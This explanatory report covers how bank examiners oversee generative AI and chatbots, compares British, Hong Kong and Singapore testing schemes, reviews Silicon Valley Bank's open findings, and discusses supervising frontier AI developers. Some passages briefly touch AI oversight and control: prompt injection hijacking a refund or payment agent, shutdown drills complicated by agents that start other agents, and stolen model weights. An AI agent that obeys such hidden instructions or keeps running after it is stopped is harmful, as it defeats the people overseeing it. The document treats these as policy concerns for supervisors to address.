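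No agency appears to have published a count of examiners with these skills. GAO reported that financial regulators had offered their staff training on AI, including some on generative AI. But at the end of 2024 none of them used generative AI in supervision, so examiners had little chance to learn its weaknesses through their own work. Representatives of three private organisations told GAO that inexperienced examiners might burden firms with unwarranted examinations or criticism.

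The OCC has some experience with AI in general, having reviewed it at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023. Many of the banks managed the risks satisfactorily, but some had classified AI models as low risk, which can mean weaker controls and less frequent checks. All seven provided limited information about their efforts to evaluate bias. The OCC issued no MRAs in that review. Across all its work from fiscal year 2020 until GAO's report, it issued 17 related to AI, or roughly three a year, so most of its examiners will never have written an AI-related MRA.

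Agencies have also been shrinking. In October 2025, Bowman told staff that the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division would lose about 30% of its positions by the end of 2026, leaving about 350. That figure excludes examiners at the regional reserve banks, but the cut could weaken the central staff who would most naturally write a common set of test questions for them.

### How the July 2026 statement changes access

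Records of a bank's own attacks on its chatbot would be among the best evidence for an examiner, but a criminal could use them to repeat the attacks. A joint statement that the three federal agencies issued in July 2026 may therefore affect how examiners see these records. The agencies will rely on a bank's managers to identify material they consider highly sensitive, and will then decide whether to handle it differently, according to Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026). Examples include technical details of weak IT controls and detailed results of penetration tests, in which hired hackers attack the bank's systems. A list of prompts that defeat the bank's chatbot would be very similar.

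The agencies designed the new procedures to ensure that examiners keep access to such material "at all times during an examination", according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). Examiners may read it at the bank or directly on the bank's systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version.

The choice among these options matters a lot for testing. An examiner who reads the full results at the bank can mark some answers again and ask an employee to rerun a few attacks. But if the results must stay there, a specialist in another city may not see them, and examiners will find it harder to try one bank's successful attacks on another bank's chatbot. A summary is much weaker evidence, because it might give the number of successful attacks without the conversations, so the examiner would have to trust the bank's marking.

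Banks have good reasons to be cautious about sharing sensitive data with regulators. The banking agencies' statement on handling such data, described in ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026), came more than a year after the OCC told Congress that intruders had accessed highly sensitive information. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, complains in *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) that institutions can see little of how their data is handled after it leaves their systems. The Bank Policy Institute (BPI) welcomed the prospect of banks keeping control of highly sensitive data.

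The agencies also promised to notify banks of a material breach within 72 hours. According to the Federal Reserve's announcement, the 72 hours run from discovery, but Orrick explains that they start only when the agency has reason to believe a breach occurred and has identified the affected banks. Reaching that point could take much longer than three days. The statement also covers community banks.

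### Live testing in Britain, Hong Kong and Singapore

The FCA's AI Live Testing comes closest to a supervisor testing generative AI in use, though it also accepts other kinds of AI. Firms apply with a system that is nearly ready for customers. The FCA and its contractor Advai, which specialises in testing AI, discuss the system's risks with the firm and review its plans for tests and monitoring. The firm itself then tests the system with real customers against the risks and metrics from that review, and the two sides evaluate the results together, according to the FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference*.

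Each cohort was to have about five to ten firms and last about six months. This gives the FCA months of results from real customers, with metrics chosen beforehand, which an examiner's visit can't provide. Towers (2026) explained in *AI Live Testing* that the FCA looks at the whole system, including human oversight and controls on inputs and outputs, because a model's risks depend on how a firm uses it.

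However, the FCA describes the scheme as exploratory and excludes auditing and technical certification, so it is not an examination. Firms volunteer and must already have done some testing, so their results may be better than a typical firm's. Some respondents to the 2025 consultation wanted the scheme kept separate from ordinary supervision. Separation could make firms more candid, but an examiner can't promise to ignore a serious fault.

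The results are not yet public. Under the January 2026 terms, an evaluation was due towards the end of the year, but the FCA (2026) later moved it to the first quarter of 2027. The second cohort began testing in April and was due to finish by the end of 2026.

Hong Kong's regulator, the HKMA, has published more. With Cyberport, a technology hub, it gave 10 banks computing power and supervisory feedback to try out 15 uses of generative AI, such as chatbots and fraud detection. The banks ran the validation themselves: they tried ambiguous and misleading inputs, compared different models, and in some cases had customers or employees rate the results. For chatbots, the HKMA lists metrics such as the share of answers that agree with the bank's stored information and the share that are made up.

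One of the HKMA's case studies shows why an examiner should ask what a score measures. A bank trained a model on 1,000 examples to draft reports of suspicious transactions. Its scores on BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely a draft's wording matches a text written by a person, rose from below 0.02 to above 0.86 out of 1. A draft that named the wrong account could still score well, because one wrong number barely changes the wording. The HKMA called the result excellent, but the scores are better evidence that the model learned to write like an investigator than that its reports were correct.

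The headline results were mostly about speed. Banks cut the time to prepare such reports by 30% to 80%, according to The Standard's *HKMA GenAI sandbox shows substantial benefits for banks*. The HKMA (2025) planned a second round of trials for early 2026. According to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, four Hong Kong regulators then chose 36 projects from 30 financial institutions for a larger scheme focused on agents, including agents that handle payments and AI that supervises other AI. Trials under the larger scheme were due to begin later in 2026. Participants must send their regulator a final report, according to a circular from the Insurance Authority (2026).

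Singapore has relied more on reviewing banks' practices and setting expectations than on live trials. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) reviewed major banks' use of AI in 2024 and drew on that review for its new guidelines, Fintech News Singapore reported. The guidelines cover every financial institution and all forms of AI, including the generative systems that US agencies left out of SR 26-2. Institutions are also accountable for AI that third parties develop or run for them, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

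MAS issued its final AI risk management guidelines on 7 October 2026, but institutions have until October 2027 to meet some expectations and until October 2028 to meet the rest. MAS will consult in 2027 on whether AI agents need further guidance (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*).

| Supervisor | Who tested the AI | The supervisor's part | Published by early December 2026 |
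|---|---|---|---|
| FCA | The firms, with real customers | Reviews the plan and evaluates results with the firm | Terms and consultation responses; evaluation due in 2027 |
| HKMA | The banks, in a controlled environment | Selects projects and gives feedback | Methods, case studies and some scores |
| MAS | No tests by MAS are publicly known | Reviews practices and sets expectations | Guidelines |

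US examiners could follow the same sequence as the FCA but make participation mandatory. Before a bank launched a chatbot, they could discuss with the bank which errors matter and how it will count them. After six months, they could draw and grade a random sample of the logged answers and add some difficult questions of their own. The bank's logs would provide more answers than an examiner could generate. Discussing the measures before launch would make it harder for the bank to pick a flattering metric afterwards, and examiners would learn much more in a few days than if they had to build a test from scratch.

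## Whether examination findings change what banks do

A good test of a chatbot protects customers only if the bank fixes the problems the test reveals. Outsiders can rarely check whether banks do this, because examination findings are confidential. After Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the Federal Reserve made a rare exception and released confidential letters it had sent the bank, judging that the public interest outweighed secrecy.

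### What examiners found at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank relied on a narrow group of customers and on deposits above the federal insurance limit. It invested much of this money in long-term securities while interest rates were low, and those securities lost value when rates rose. By then the bank had removed its hedges, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Depositors then rushed to withdraw their money.

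The Federal Reserve's own review, led by Michael Barr and published in April 2023, lists 31 supervisory findings that were still open when the bank failed, not counting four on consumer compliance. Twelve were matters requiring immediate attention, a more urgent form of MRA. The table regroups all 31 by subject.

| Subject | Open findings | Open for more than two years |
|---|---|---|
| Technology, data and vendors | 15 | 7 |
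| Liquidity | 6 | 0 |
| Lending and credit losses | 3 | 0 |
| Board, internal audit and risk management | 3 | 0 |
| Money laundering and sanctions | 2 | 0 |
| Interest rate risk | 1 | 0 |
| Trust services | 1 | 0 |

Examiners issued the only finding on interest rate risk, which concerned the bank's simulations and models, less than four months before the failure. All seven of the oldest findings were about technology, data or vendors, and a finding about a chatbot would probably have belonged in that group. The bank did fix some problems, since supervisors had issued 54 findings since 2019 and had apparently closed about 23 of them.

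Supervisors rated the bank 2, or satisfactory, overall and 1 for liquidity every year from 2017 to 2021. They began raising problems with governance in 2018 but still rated management satisfactory for that year and the next two, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. They did not lower the overall and management ratings to 3 until August 2022. The rating for sensitivity to market risk, which covers interest rates, was still 2 when the bank failed.

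Examiners had seen much of the danger. In November 2021 they told the bank that it was not managing liquidity risk well enough. On 1 December 2022 they warned senior Federal Reserve officials that customers had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year. They also noted that the bank could face large losses if it had to sell securities to pay depositors.

Action was slow partly because supervisors wanted more evidence. In autumn 2021 they considered rating the bank's governance deficient, but decided they could not yet justify it because another team had rated the bank satisfactory a few months before. That year they also warned the bank of a memorandum about its IT, then dropped the idea because they expected policymakers not to pursue it. After the August 2022 downgrade they planned a memorandum of understanding, which was still a draft when the bank failed. Staff told Barr's reviewers that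 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof, although no formal policy required it.

### Too much process or too little force

One explanation is that examiners spent their effort on the wrong things. In testimony published by the House Oversight Committee (2023), a witness likened their work to "examination-as-management consulting" and wanted them to concentrate on the core financial risks that brought the bank down. The findings give this view some support, since fifteen concerned technology, data and vendors and one concerned interest rates.

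Barr put more weight on weak follow-through. "Federal Reserve supervisors failed to take forceful enough action," he said (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'*). The Federal Reserve (2023) also acknowledged that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities as it grew. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the inspector general blamed the supervisory staff more than Barr did and did not blame a less assertive culture.

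Each explanation fits a different part of the record. Examiners largely missed the interest rate risk, which is a failure of attention. But they identified the liquidity risk and had six findings open on it for 16 months. Those findings look procedural, covering such things as the design of a stress test, a framework of limits and a contingency plan, but they were about the risk that materialised in March 2023. A rule against criticising process would therefore have put some of the most relevant findings in doubt.

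Barr's review also found that the bank had changed the assumptions behind its risk measures, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the underlying risk. A bank could similarly lower a chatbot's measured risk by narrowing its definition of a wrong answer.

### What research shows about supervision's effects

A failed bank is a poor guide to whether examination findings usually lead banks to correct their faults, because banks that did so and survived don't get a public review. Two studies offer broader evidence.

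In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used records of supervisors' working hours and found that the largest banks in each of the 12 Federal Reserve districts receive extra attention, even after allowing for their size and complexity. A bank that is among the largest in one district could rank much lower in another, so the researchers could compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision. The banks that received more attention had safer loans and less volatile results, and suffered less in downturns, but they did not grow more slowly or earn less.

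*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, 2021) studies what happened after the office that supervised savings institutions in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas in 1983. Most of its supervisory staff did not move, and examinations fell sharply. The institutions it supervised then grew faster and took more risk than comparable ones elsewhere. The move was not a response to how risky they were, so this is fairly good evidence that the loss of supervision helped cause the difference.

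Neither study isolates the effect of a written finding. Examiners might reduce risk through an MRA, an awkward question or the prospect of their next visit. Both studies also measure financial risk. The unresolved findings at Silicon Valley Bank are a reason to doubt that banks fix technology problems as readily as they adjust their lending.

### A higher bar for criticism

The agencies have since made it harder to issue a finding. The Federal Reserve began in November 2025 with *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025). *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) added a test in April 2026. To issue an MRA over a threat to a bank's safety, staff must determine that a fault creates "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, or has already done significant harm. They also need enough evidence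 to make their estimate plausible.

An enforcement action over an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal probability of abnormal harm", where abnormal means substantially higher than significant. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in its favourable analysis *Federal Reserve Board Clarifies and Amplifies Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), judged that this standard met or exceeded what many in the industry had argued for. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026), dated 24 September, covers additional issues and may have changed some of these details.

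The OCC and the FDIC adopted a binding rule that took effect in November. Crowell & Moring noted that the Federal Reserve did not join the rule but has comparable standards in its guidance. Jones Day's *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency and Consistency* (2026) reports that the OCC also made its manual on MRAs public for the first time.

The two agencies can issue an MRA if they reasonably expect an imprudent practice to cause material financial harm, but can call it unsafe or unsound only if such harm is likely. They declined to attach a percentage to either test because they thought one would give "a false sense of precision" (Federal Register). Harm means damage to capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk. Damage to a bank's reputation alone does not count.

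The Federal Reserve has also changed how its examiners close findings. Under its October 2025 instructions, they were to close a finding once the bank had fixed the fault, then monitor whether the fix lasted. Under the April version, they are not to test whether the fix lasts, but should issue a new finding if it does not. They should normally accept the internal auditors' confirmation of the fix if it is satisfactory.

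Closing an MRA once auditors confirm the correction works better for a missing policy than for a language model. A bank could correct its chatbot's answers about dispute deadlines in March, have its auditors confirm the correction, and see the error return in May after the vendor updates the model. The examiners would have closed the MRA by then, and somebody would have to discover the error again.

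The Federal Reserve's open findings for five groups of banks fell by about a third in the second half of 2025, from 2,462 to 1,618, according to PwC's *Our Take* (2026). For the largest US banks, the count fell from 230 to 121. Banks may have fixed many of these faults, but Bowman told Congress that the Federal Reserve had closed or downgraded some findings because they did not fit its new principles. The totals therefore don't measure how much banks improved.

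### Whether an untested agent could draw a finding

If a bank lets an AI agent issue refunds without ever testing it, and the agent has caused no known loss, OCC or FDIC examiners could in principle issue a matter requiring attention (MRA). In most cases, though, they could probably offer only an observation, which the bank may ignore.

Examiners would first have to show that the bank had departed from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. The agencies refused to publish a list of these standards and left the matter to examiners' judgement. They agreed with commenters that banks need not adopt best practices. Launching a payment agent with no tests would be hard to defend as prudent, but a bank that had run fifty easy tests would have a better argument.

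The financial test is harder to meet. If the refund agent could pay out at most $1 million before anyone noticed a fault, the loss would be 0.01% of capital at a bank with $10 billion of capital and 2% at a bank with $50 million. However, the agencies apply a higher threshold of materiality to smaller and simpler banks. At large, complex banks they look more closely at individual business lines, but not at products that are immaterial to the bank as a whole. The agent might therefore not lead to an MRA at either bank.

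Examiners must also rely on "objective facts and sound reasoning", and speculation about future harm is not enough. If a bank has not tested its system, examiners lack the test results they would need as facts. A bank that had tested its agent and recorded a 2% error rate would therefore give them more evidence than a bank that had done no testing. Examiners could produce the missing results by running trials on a test copy of the agent, but they would still have to connect the errors to material harm.

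The Federal Reserve's principles reduce the penalty a bank faces for finding its own faults. If the bank finds a fault itself and promptly starts a reasonable correction, examiners will presumptively treat the fault as an observation, even if it would otherwise merit an MRA. The OCC and the FDIC considered ending MRAs based on internal auditors' findings but did not do so.

An agent with wide access to a bank's systems would be a stronger candidate for an MRA. The two agencies accept that a cybersecurity weakness can justify an MRA before it causes any loss, depending on how likely and severe the harm would be. Their example is a bank that runs unsupported operating systems and manages software patches poorly, since attackers commonly exploit both. By the same reasoning, examiners could issue an MRA over an agent that an attacker might hijack with hidden instructions and use to disrupt payments.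 They would need evidence that the attack was realistic and that other controls would not stop it.

Under the Federal Reserve's April text, it would clearly count as significant harm if the bank ceased to be well capitalised or if a significant amount of cash left it in a short time. A refund agent with a $200 limit could hardly cause either outcome, but an agent that managed the bank's own cash might.

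Examiners do not need to meet the financial test if the agent has already committed a substantive violation of banking law, even if the effect on customers is not financial. They could use this exception for an agent that rejected payment disputes without a proper investigation, but not at a bank with more than $10 billion in assets, where the CFPB is mostly responsible for such laws. Until a violation happens, even if it is imminent, examiners can only make an observation unless they can meet the financial test.

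A bank's failure to test its generative AI is not usually a violation in itself, because the agencies don't count a departure from the 1995 safety and soundness standards as a breach of law. Failing to test an AI agent that dismissed money laundering alerts might be a violation, because the Bank Secrecy Act requires independent testing of a bank's anti-money-laundering programme. The OCC could also issue a notice of deficiency.

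If examiners make only an observation and the bank ignores it, they can't turn it into an MRA at the next examination for that reason alone. The bank or its circumstances must have changed enough to meet the test for an MRA. With an AI agent, that could happen quickly, for example if the bank raised the agent's spending limit from $200 to $20,000.

### The argument over the new limits

The agencies argue that examiners' time is limited and that banks fail because of financial losses. The OCC expects fewer MRAs to save banks more than $100 million a year, including savings on consultants' fees and employees' time. Bowman described the Federal Reserve's approach as "not about narrowing our focus—it is about sharpening it" (Federal Reserve, 2025). Barr cautioned against narrowing oversight, according to Orrick's *Fed issues new supervisory principles* (2025).

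Opponents of the OCC and FDIC rule wrote that supervisors who wait until harm is likely will often act too late, and that poor procedures can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies replied that this link did not match their supervisory experience. They conceded that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, but thought this unlikely.

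They also believe that the new MRA standard could have dealt with the risks at Silicon Valley Bank, because a steep rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. They are probably right about the standard, but the bank's examiners already had the power to issue such findings. Those examiners lost time gathering support for a downgrade. The Federal Reserve now requires its staff to have evidence for an estimate of both probability and severity, which could slow them further. The new principles also tell staff to act as early as possible, and having fewer minor findings to track may help them do so. It is too soon to know which effect will be stronger.

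AI has intensified the dispute. At a June 2026 hearing, Comptroller Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, told a House committee that his agency had revised its model risk guidance to avoid impeding banks' use of AI. Representative Maxine Waters, the committee's top Democrat, criticised a deregulatory agenda that she thought had weakened consumer protection, according to Orrick's *Prudential regulators testify before House Financial Services Committee* (2026).

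Senator Elizabeth Warren called in October for scrapping the new limits because of AI-enabled risks, Law360 reported. Her concern is well founded for systems like the refund agent, where there may be no evidence of harm until customers have been hurt. It is less clear for cyber risk, because the OCC and the FDIC explicitly allow findings before a loss. Bowman has also said that banks should keep managing material non-financial risks such as cybersecurity, according to Patomak's *Vice Chair Bowman Elaborates on Supervisory Priorities and Examination Approach*.

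### The pause in cyber examinations

Regulators have also had to decide whether examinations interfere with banks' repairs to their systems. In April 2026 the AI developer Anthropic limited access to Mythos, a model it warned could help people carry out cyberattacks. The Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve summoned Wall Street's leaders to discuss the danger. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that in May the Federal Reserve and the OCC were pausing some cyber examinations of the largest banks to give them time to strengthen their systems.

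The sources said that examiners were still working with the banks on cyber issues and that a delay did not mean less oversight. PwC reported that Bowman told the House committee on 4 June that cyber examinations were continuing. That is consistent with the reported pause, which covered only some examinations at some banks. Neither agency has said publicly which examinations it delayed or for how long.

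A short pause was reasonable if the same employees would otherwise have had to both answer examiners' requests and repair software. One source told Noonan and colleagues that the OCC was also trying out Mythos itself, which could teach its staff more about the threat than another round of documents would. But a pause risks leaving a bank's repairs unchecked during the months when its systems are changing fastest.

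The largest banks acted without waiting for an MRA. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in May that he thought the bank had hundreds of people working on the problem full time. At Silicon Valley Bank, an urgent finding about fixing software vulnerabilities was still open after two years and nine months. The comparison is unfair to Silicon Valley Bank, because JPMorgan is far richer and could test the threat itself, but it suggests that a demonstrated weakness can prompt a bank to act faster than a written criticism can.

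## What oversight of frontier AI developers could take from bank supervision

No US agency examines frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, the way the OCC examines a bank. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting access to its safety work and training. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent.

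### Who proposes supervision and who objects

On 30 November, Amodei outlined federal legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public, and evaluators inside each company would have "roughly employee-like access", according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). Amodei also wants to limit the speed of development by requiring companies to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build its successors.

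Anthropic has taken smaller steps voluntarily. It plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on improving later models, and it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, thinks nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that didn't restrain itself could put the public at risk.

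Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for government supervision in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI. He thinks bank supervision works by combining access to private information with discretion over how to act on it. A government that doesn't yet know which rules it needs can use the access to learn, share good practices among companies, and intervene more forcefully if it finds a serious risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes third-party auditors instead, with several levels of assurance that depend on how much the auditors can see and verify.

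Axios reported in December that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks had made the same charge in August, which Fortune (2026) described at the time as a claim that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win government action that suits it. He also worries about competition with China. In June he warned that restricting access to the most advanced American models could undercut Trump's strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

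The charge of capture is plausible in one respect, since Anthropic has already paid for many of the practices it wants the law to require of its rivals. But Quartz (2026) reported that the framework Anthropic published in June would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and only companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending, so a start-up with ten employees would be exempt. Having somebody other than Anthropic set the thresholds would probably be a better reply to Sacks's worry than rejecting supervision.

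Other critics think the industry already has too much say. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all.

### Resident staff and the right to stay

Each of the largest US banks has dedicated examiners. In 2014, the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. By October 2026, Anthropic had brought in six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, counts roughly five frontier developers, so a government could match the Federal Reserve's teams with 75 to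 100 people. Pay and expertise would be bigger obstacles than the number of people needed.

Resident evaluators can learn things that they couldn't learn from a test before release. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes them watching a model develop during training, following the decisions about it and talking to employees. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would learn little about what it did while the company was using it internally.

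Anthropic can end METR's access, a power that banks don't have over their examiners. SE Gyges makes this point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), a newsletter polemic, but rejects the comparison with banking mainly on the grounds that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. SE Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees and accepts free use of the developers' models, although it refuses cash. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. These ties would matter less if METR had legal powers and somebody checked its work. Without such powers and checks, evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to be lenient.

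Funding creates a similar problem. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so an alarming finding might hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledges there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation. Banks fund the OCC too, but their fees are compulsory, so a bank can't withhold them because it dislikes a finding. A bank can switch to a state charter, though, so the OCC still has some reason to keep banks happy.

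A legal right of access should also be wider than "employee-like". Most employees of a large company can't see the board's papers or another team's secret project, but a bank examiner can ask for both. A developer's employee who misleads METR faces no specific penalty like the prison sentence a bank employee risks by lying to an examiner in writing.

Giving supervisors more access also creates risks. Wills warns that supervisors could become targets for hackers, and the theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) would be far worse than the theft of a bank's examination report. Supervisors could reduce this risk by working on the developer's own computers, much as bank examiners may now read highly sensitive material at the bank. Supervisors could also become too deferential to companies that may later offer them jobs. To limit this, a government could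 rotate them every few years, make them wait before joining a developer, and have a second team examine a single subject across all the developers.

### Confidential findings

Bank supervisors keep their findings secret partly to encourage candour and partly because a leak could start a bank run. An AI developer has no depositors, so the second reason barely applies, but it does have other secrets worth keeping, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings.

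Anthropic's August risk report shows what outsiders lose through secrecy. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic thought it plausible that the factor exceeded 2 overall, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement made Anthropic seem more certain than it was, though it was defensible because Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low.

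Publishing the uncertainty would hardly have helped an attacker. A supervisor of AI developers could therefore keep the technical evidence confidential while publishing its conclusions, how confident it is in them, and how many serious findings remain open at each company. It would be a mistake to copy in full the secrecy of US bank supervisors, who publish nothing comparable about individual banks. Outsiders learned only after Silicon Valley Bank failed how long its faults had gone unfixed.

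The opposite danger is that a company stops writing down its doubts because it expects them to be published. Bank supervisors are probably right that some candour depends on confidentiality. But a legal duty to keep certain records, including records of internal disagreements about a model's safety, would protect against this danger better than confidentiality alone.

### Challenge from inside the company

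The equivalent of effective challenge at an AI developer would be review by a team that did not train the model, can read everything about it and can stop its release.

Incentives are a particular difficulty, because AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. If a safety researcher's findings there delayed a profitable model, the researcher's own savings might lose value. The company could pay its reviewers entirely in cash, or have them report to directors who hold no shares, but it would still have to compete for researchers who could earn more elsewhere.

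SR 11-7 tests reviewers' influence by whether the bank has ever changed something because a reviewer objected, and the same test would work at an AI developer. Anthropic's six-week delay is some evidence that the company will give up time for safety. But Amodei described it as a proactive decision unrelated to any incident, so it doesn't show whether a reviewer could have forced a delay that the chief executive opposed. A supervisor could ask for a list of every time in the past two years that reviewers recommended delaying a model, and what the company did in each case. If reviewers never recommended a delay, either the models were unusually good or the reviewers had little influence.

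Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have promised something similar. In September, they and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord at the White House with four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by the board, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as an instruction to "police yourselves". The layers resemble those in a large bank, but under the accord nobody outside the company has the legal role of a bank examiner, who can tell the board that its auditors are inadequate and lower the bank's rating.

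### Which systems deserve the most attention

Bank supervisors sort banks by size, and the OCC now wants its examiners to sort uses of AI by how serious their consequences could be. A government could also sort AI developers by size. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws should cover large developers as companies, instead of particular models or uses. A supervisor could then examine how a company trains its models without waiting for a product.

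Any threshold will exempt some companies that should be supervised. Under Anthropic's June proposal, a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt however dangerous its models were. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so the models that fall below a threshold of 10²⁵ operations will be more capable each year. A supervisor would need the power to include companies below the threshold, as SR 26-2 allows for small banks with complicated models.

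Ranking a developer's systems by the consequences of their errors can produce a very different order from ranking them by sales. An unreleased model that helps write the training software for its successor has no customers, but an error in its work could affect every later model. A popular chatbot that helps people plan holidays is much less worrying. If a developer supplied its own ranking, a supervisor would have to check a few of the low-ranked systems, as an examiner would at a bank.

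### Shutdown plans and fallbacks

When a bank stops an AI agent, the bank's employees have to take over the work. A developer's job is easier in one way, because it can cut off every customer and employee who reaches a model through its servers. A supervisor could ask the developer to do this in a drill with a test copy of the model, and time how long it takes. The drill should include agents that have started other agents, since stopping the first may leave the others running.

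A drill would not help if somebody had copied the weights, because a thief could run the model on other computers. So could anyone who had downloaded a model whose weights the developer had published. Tests of a developer's security may therefore matter more than the test of its switch.

Fallbacks are harder for developers than for banks because so many other organisations depend on one model. If a government suspended a model for a week, hundreds of banks might have to answer their customers' questions by hand at the same time. A developer could keep an older, better-understood model available for use during a suspension. It would have to test that its customers' software still worked with the older model, because regulators would be reluctant to order a suspension if the fallback broke a bank's fraud alerts.

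### Penalties a supervisor would use

Bank examiners can choose from many penalties between a written observation and closing the bank. Wills would give supervisors of AI developers a similar range, from informal guidance to revoking a licence in extreme cases. In between, they could delay a release or require changes.

Intermediate penalties are important because officials hesitate to use extreme ones. If the only available order were to stop training, and that would cost a developer $1 billion, an official who found a moderately weak control would probably do nothing. An order to repair the control within 30 days, with a penalty that grows each month the repair is late, would be much easier to defend.

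Penalties also need supervisors willing to impose them. Examiners at Silicon Valley Bank saw problems for more than a year without escalating far enough. Such a delay would be worse when supervising an AI developer, whose models might improve greatly while examiners drafted a memorandum. But acting quickly can also lead to arbitrary decisions. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills's full paper, argues that supervisors often use their power effectively, even though they are sometimes subject to little oversight themselves. A developer should at least be able to appeal an order to someone who took no part in the original decision, with the order staying in force during the appeal.

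### Where developers differ from banks

Banks mostly deploy AI systems that other companies build. A bank examiner often can't see how the language model was trained, but can examine a narrow use with a known purpose, such as explaining fees. A developer's supervisor could see the training and the weights, but would have to assess a model that people might use for almost anything. The better access only partly makes up for this wider range of uses, because even someone who could read all the weights would not know how the model will behave in every situation.

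Bank supervisors have records of defaults going back decades, and they can compare a loss with the bank's capital. There is hardly any such record for the worst risks from AI. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If the loss were $300 billion, a 1% chance of it would mean an expected loss of $3 billion, but a 0.001% chance would mean only $3 million, and supervisors couldn't use past data to tell which figure was closer.

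This is a strong reason not to copy the new US standard for MRAs, which depends on a reasonable expectation of material financial harm. Under such a standard, a developer could argue before every new model that no disaster had happened yet. A supervisor of developers would need to be able to criticise a missing safeguard because of the harm it was meant to prevent.

A bank also needs a charter and, in practice, deposit insurance from the government, and it knows it could lose them. A software company can start training a model without the government's permission. Wills would change this by forbidding certain activities, such as training above a threshold of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision, which would amount to something like a charter. This requirement would bind only developers within the country's reach, and Amodei accepts that domestic rules would have to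 be combined with export controls and better security to keep China from overtaking American companies.

Finally, the United States has more than 4,000 banks, so a supervisor can see which ones are unusual. Five developers are too few even for a comparison like the EBA's, which covered 43 banks. If three of them agree about a danger and two don't, the majority may just have read the same papers. A supervisor would have to rely more on the merits of each company's evidence and less on what prudent companies generally do. With so few developers, though, a supervisor can study each one closely.

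### The powers that exist now

The European Commission has the strongest legal powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026).

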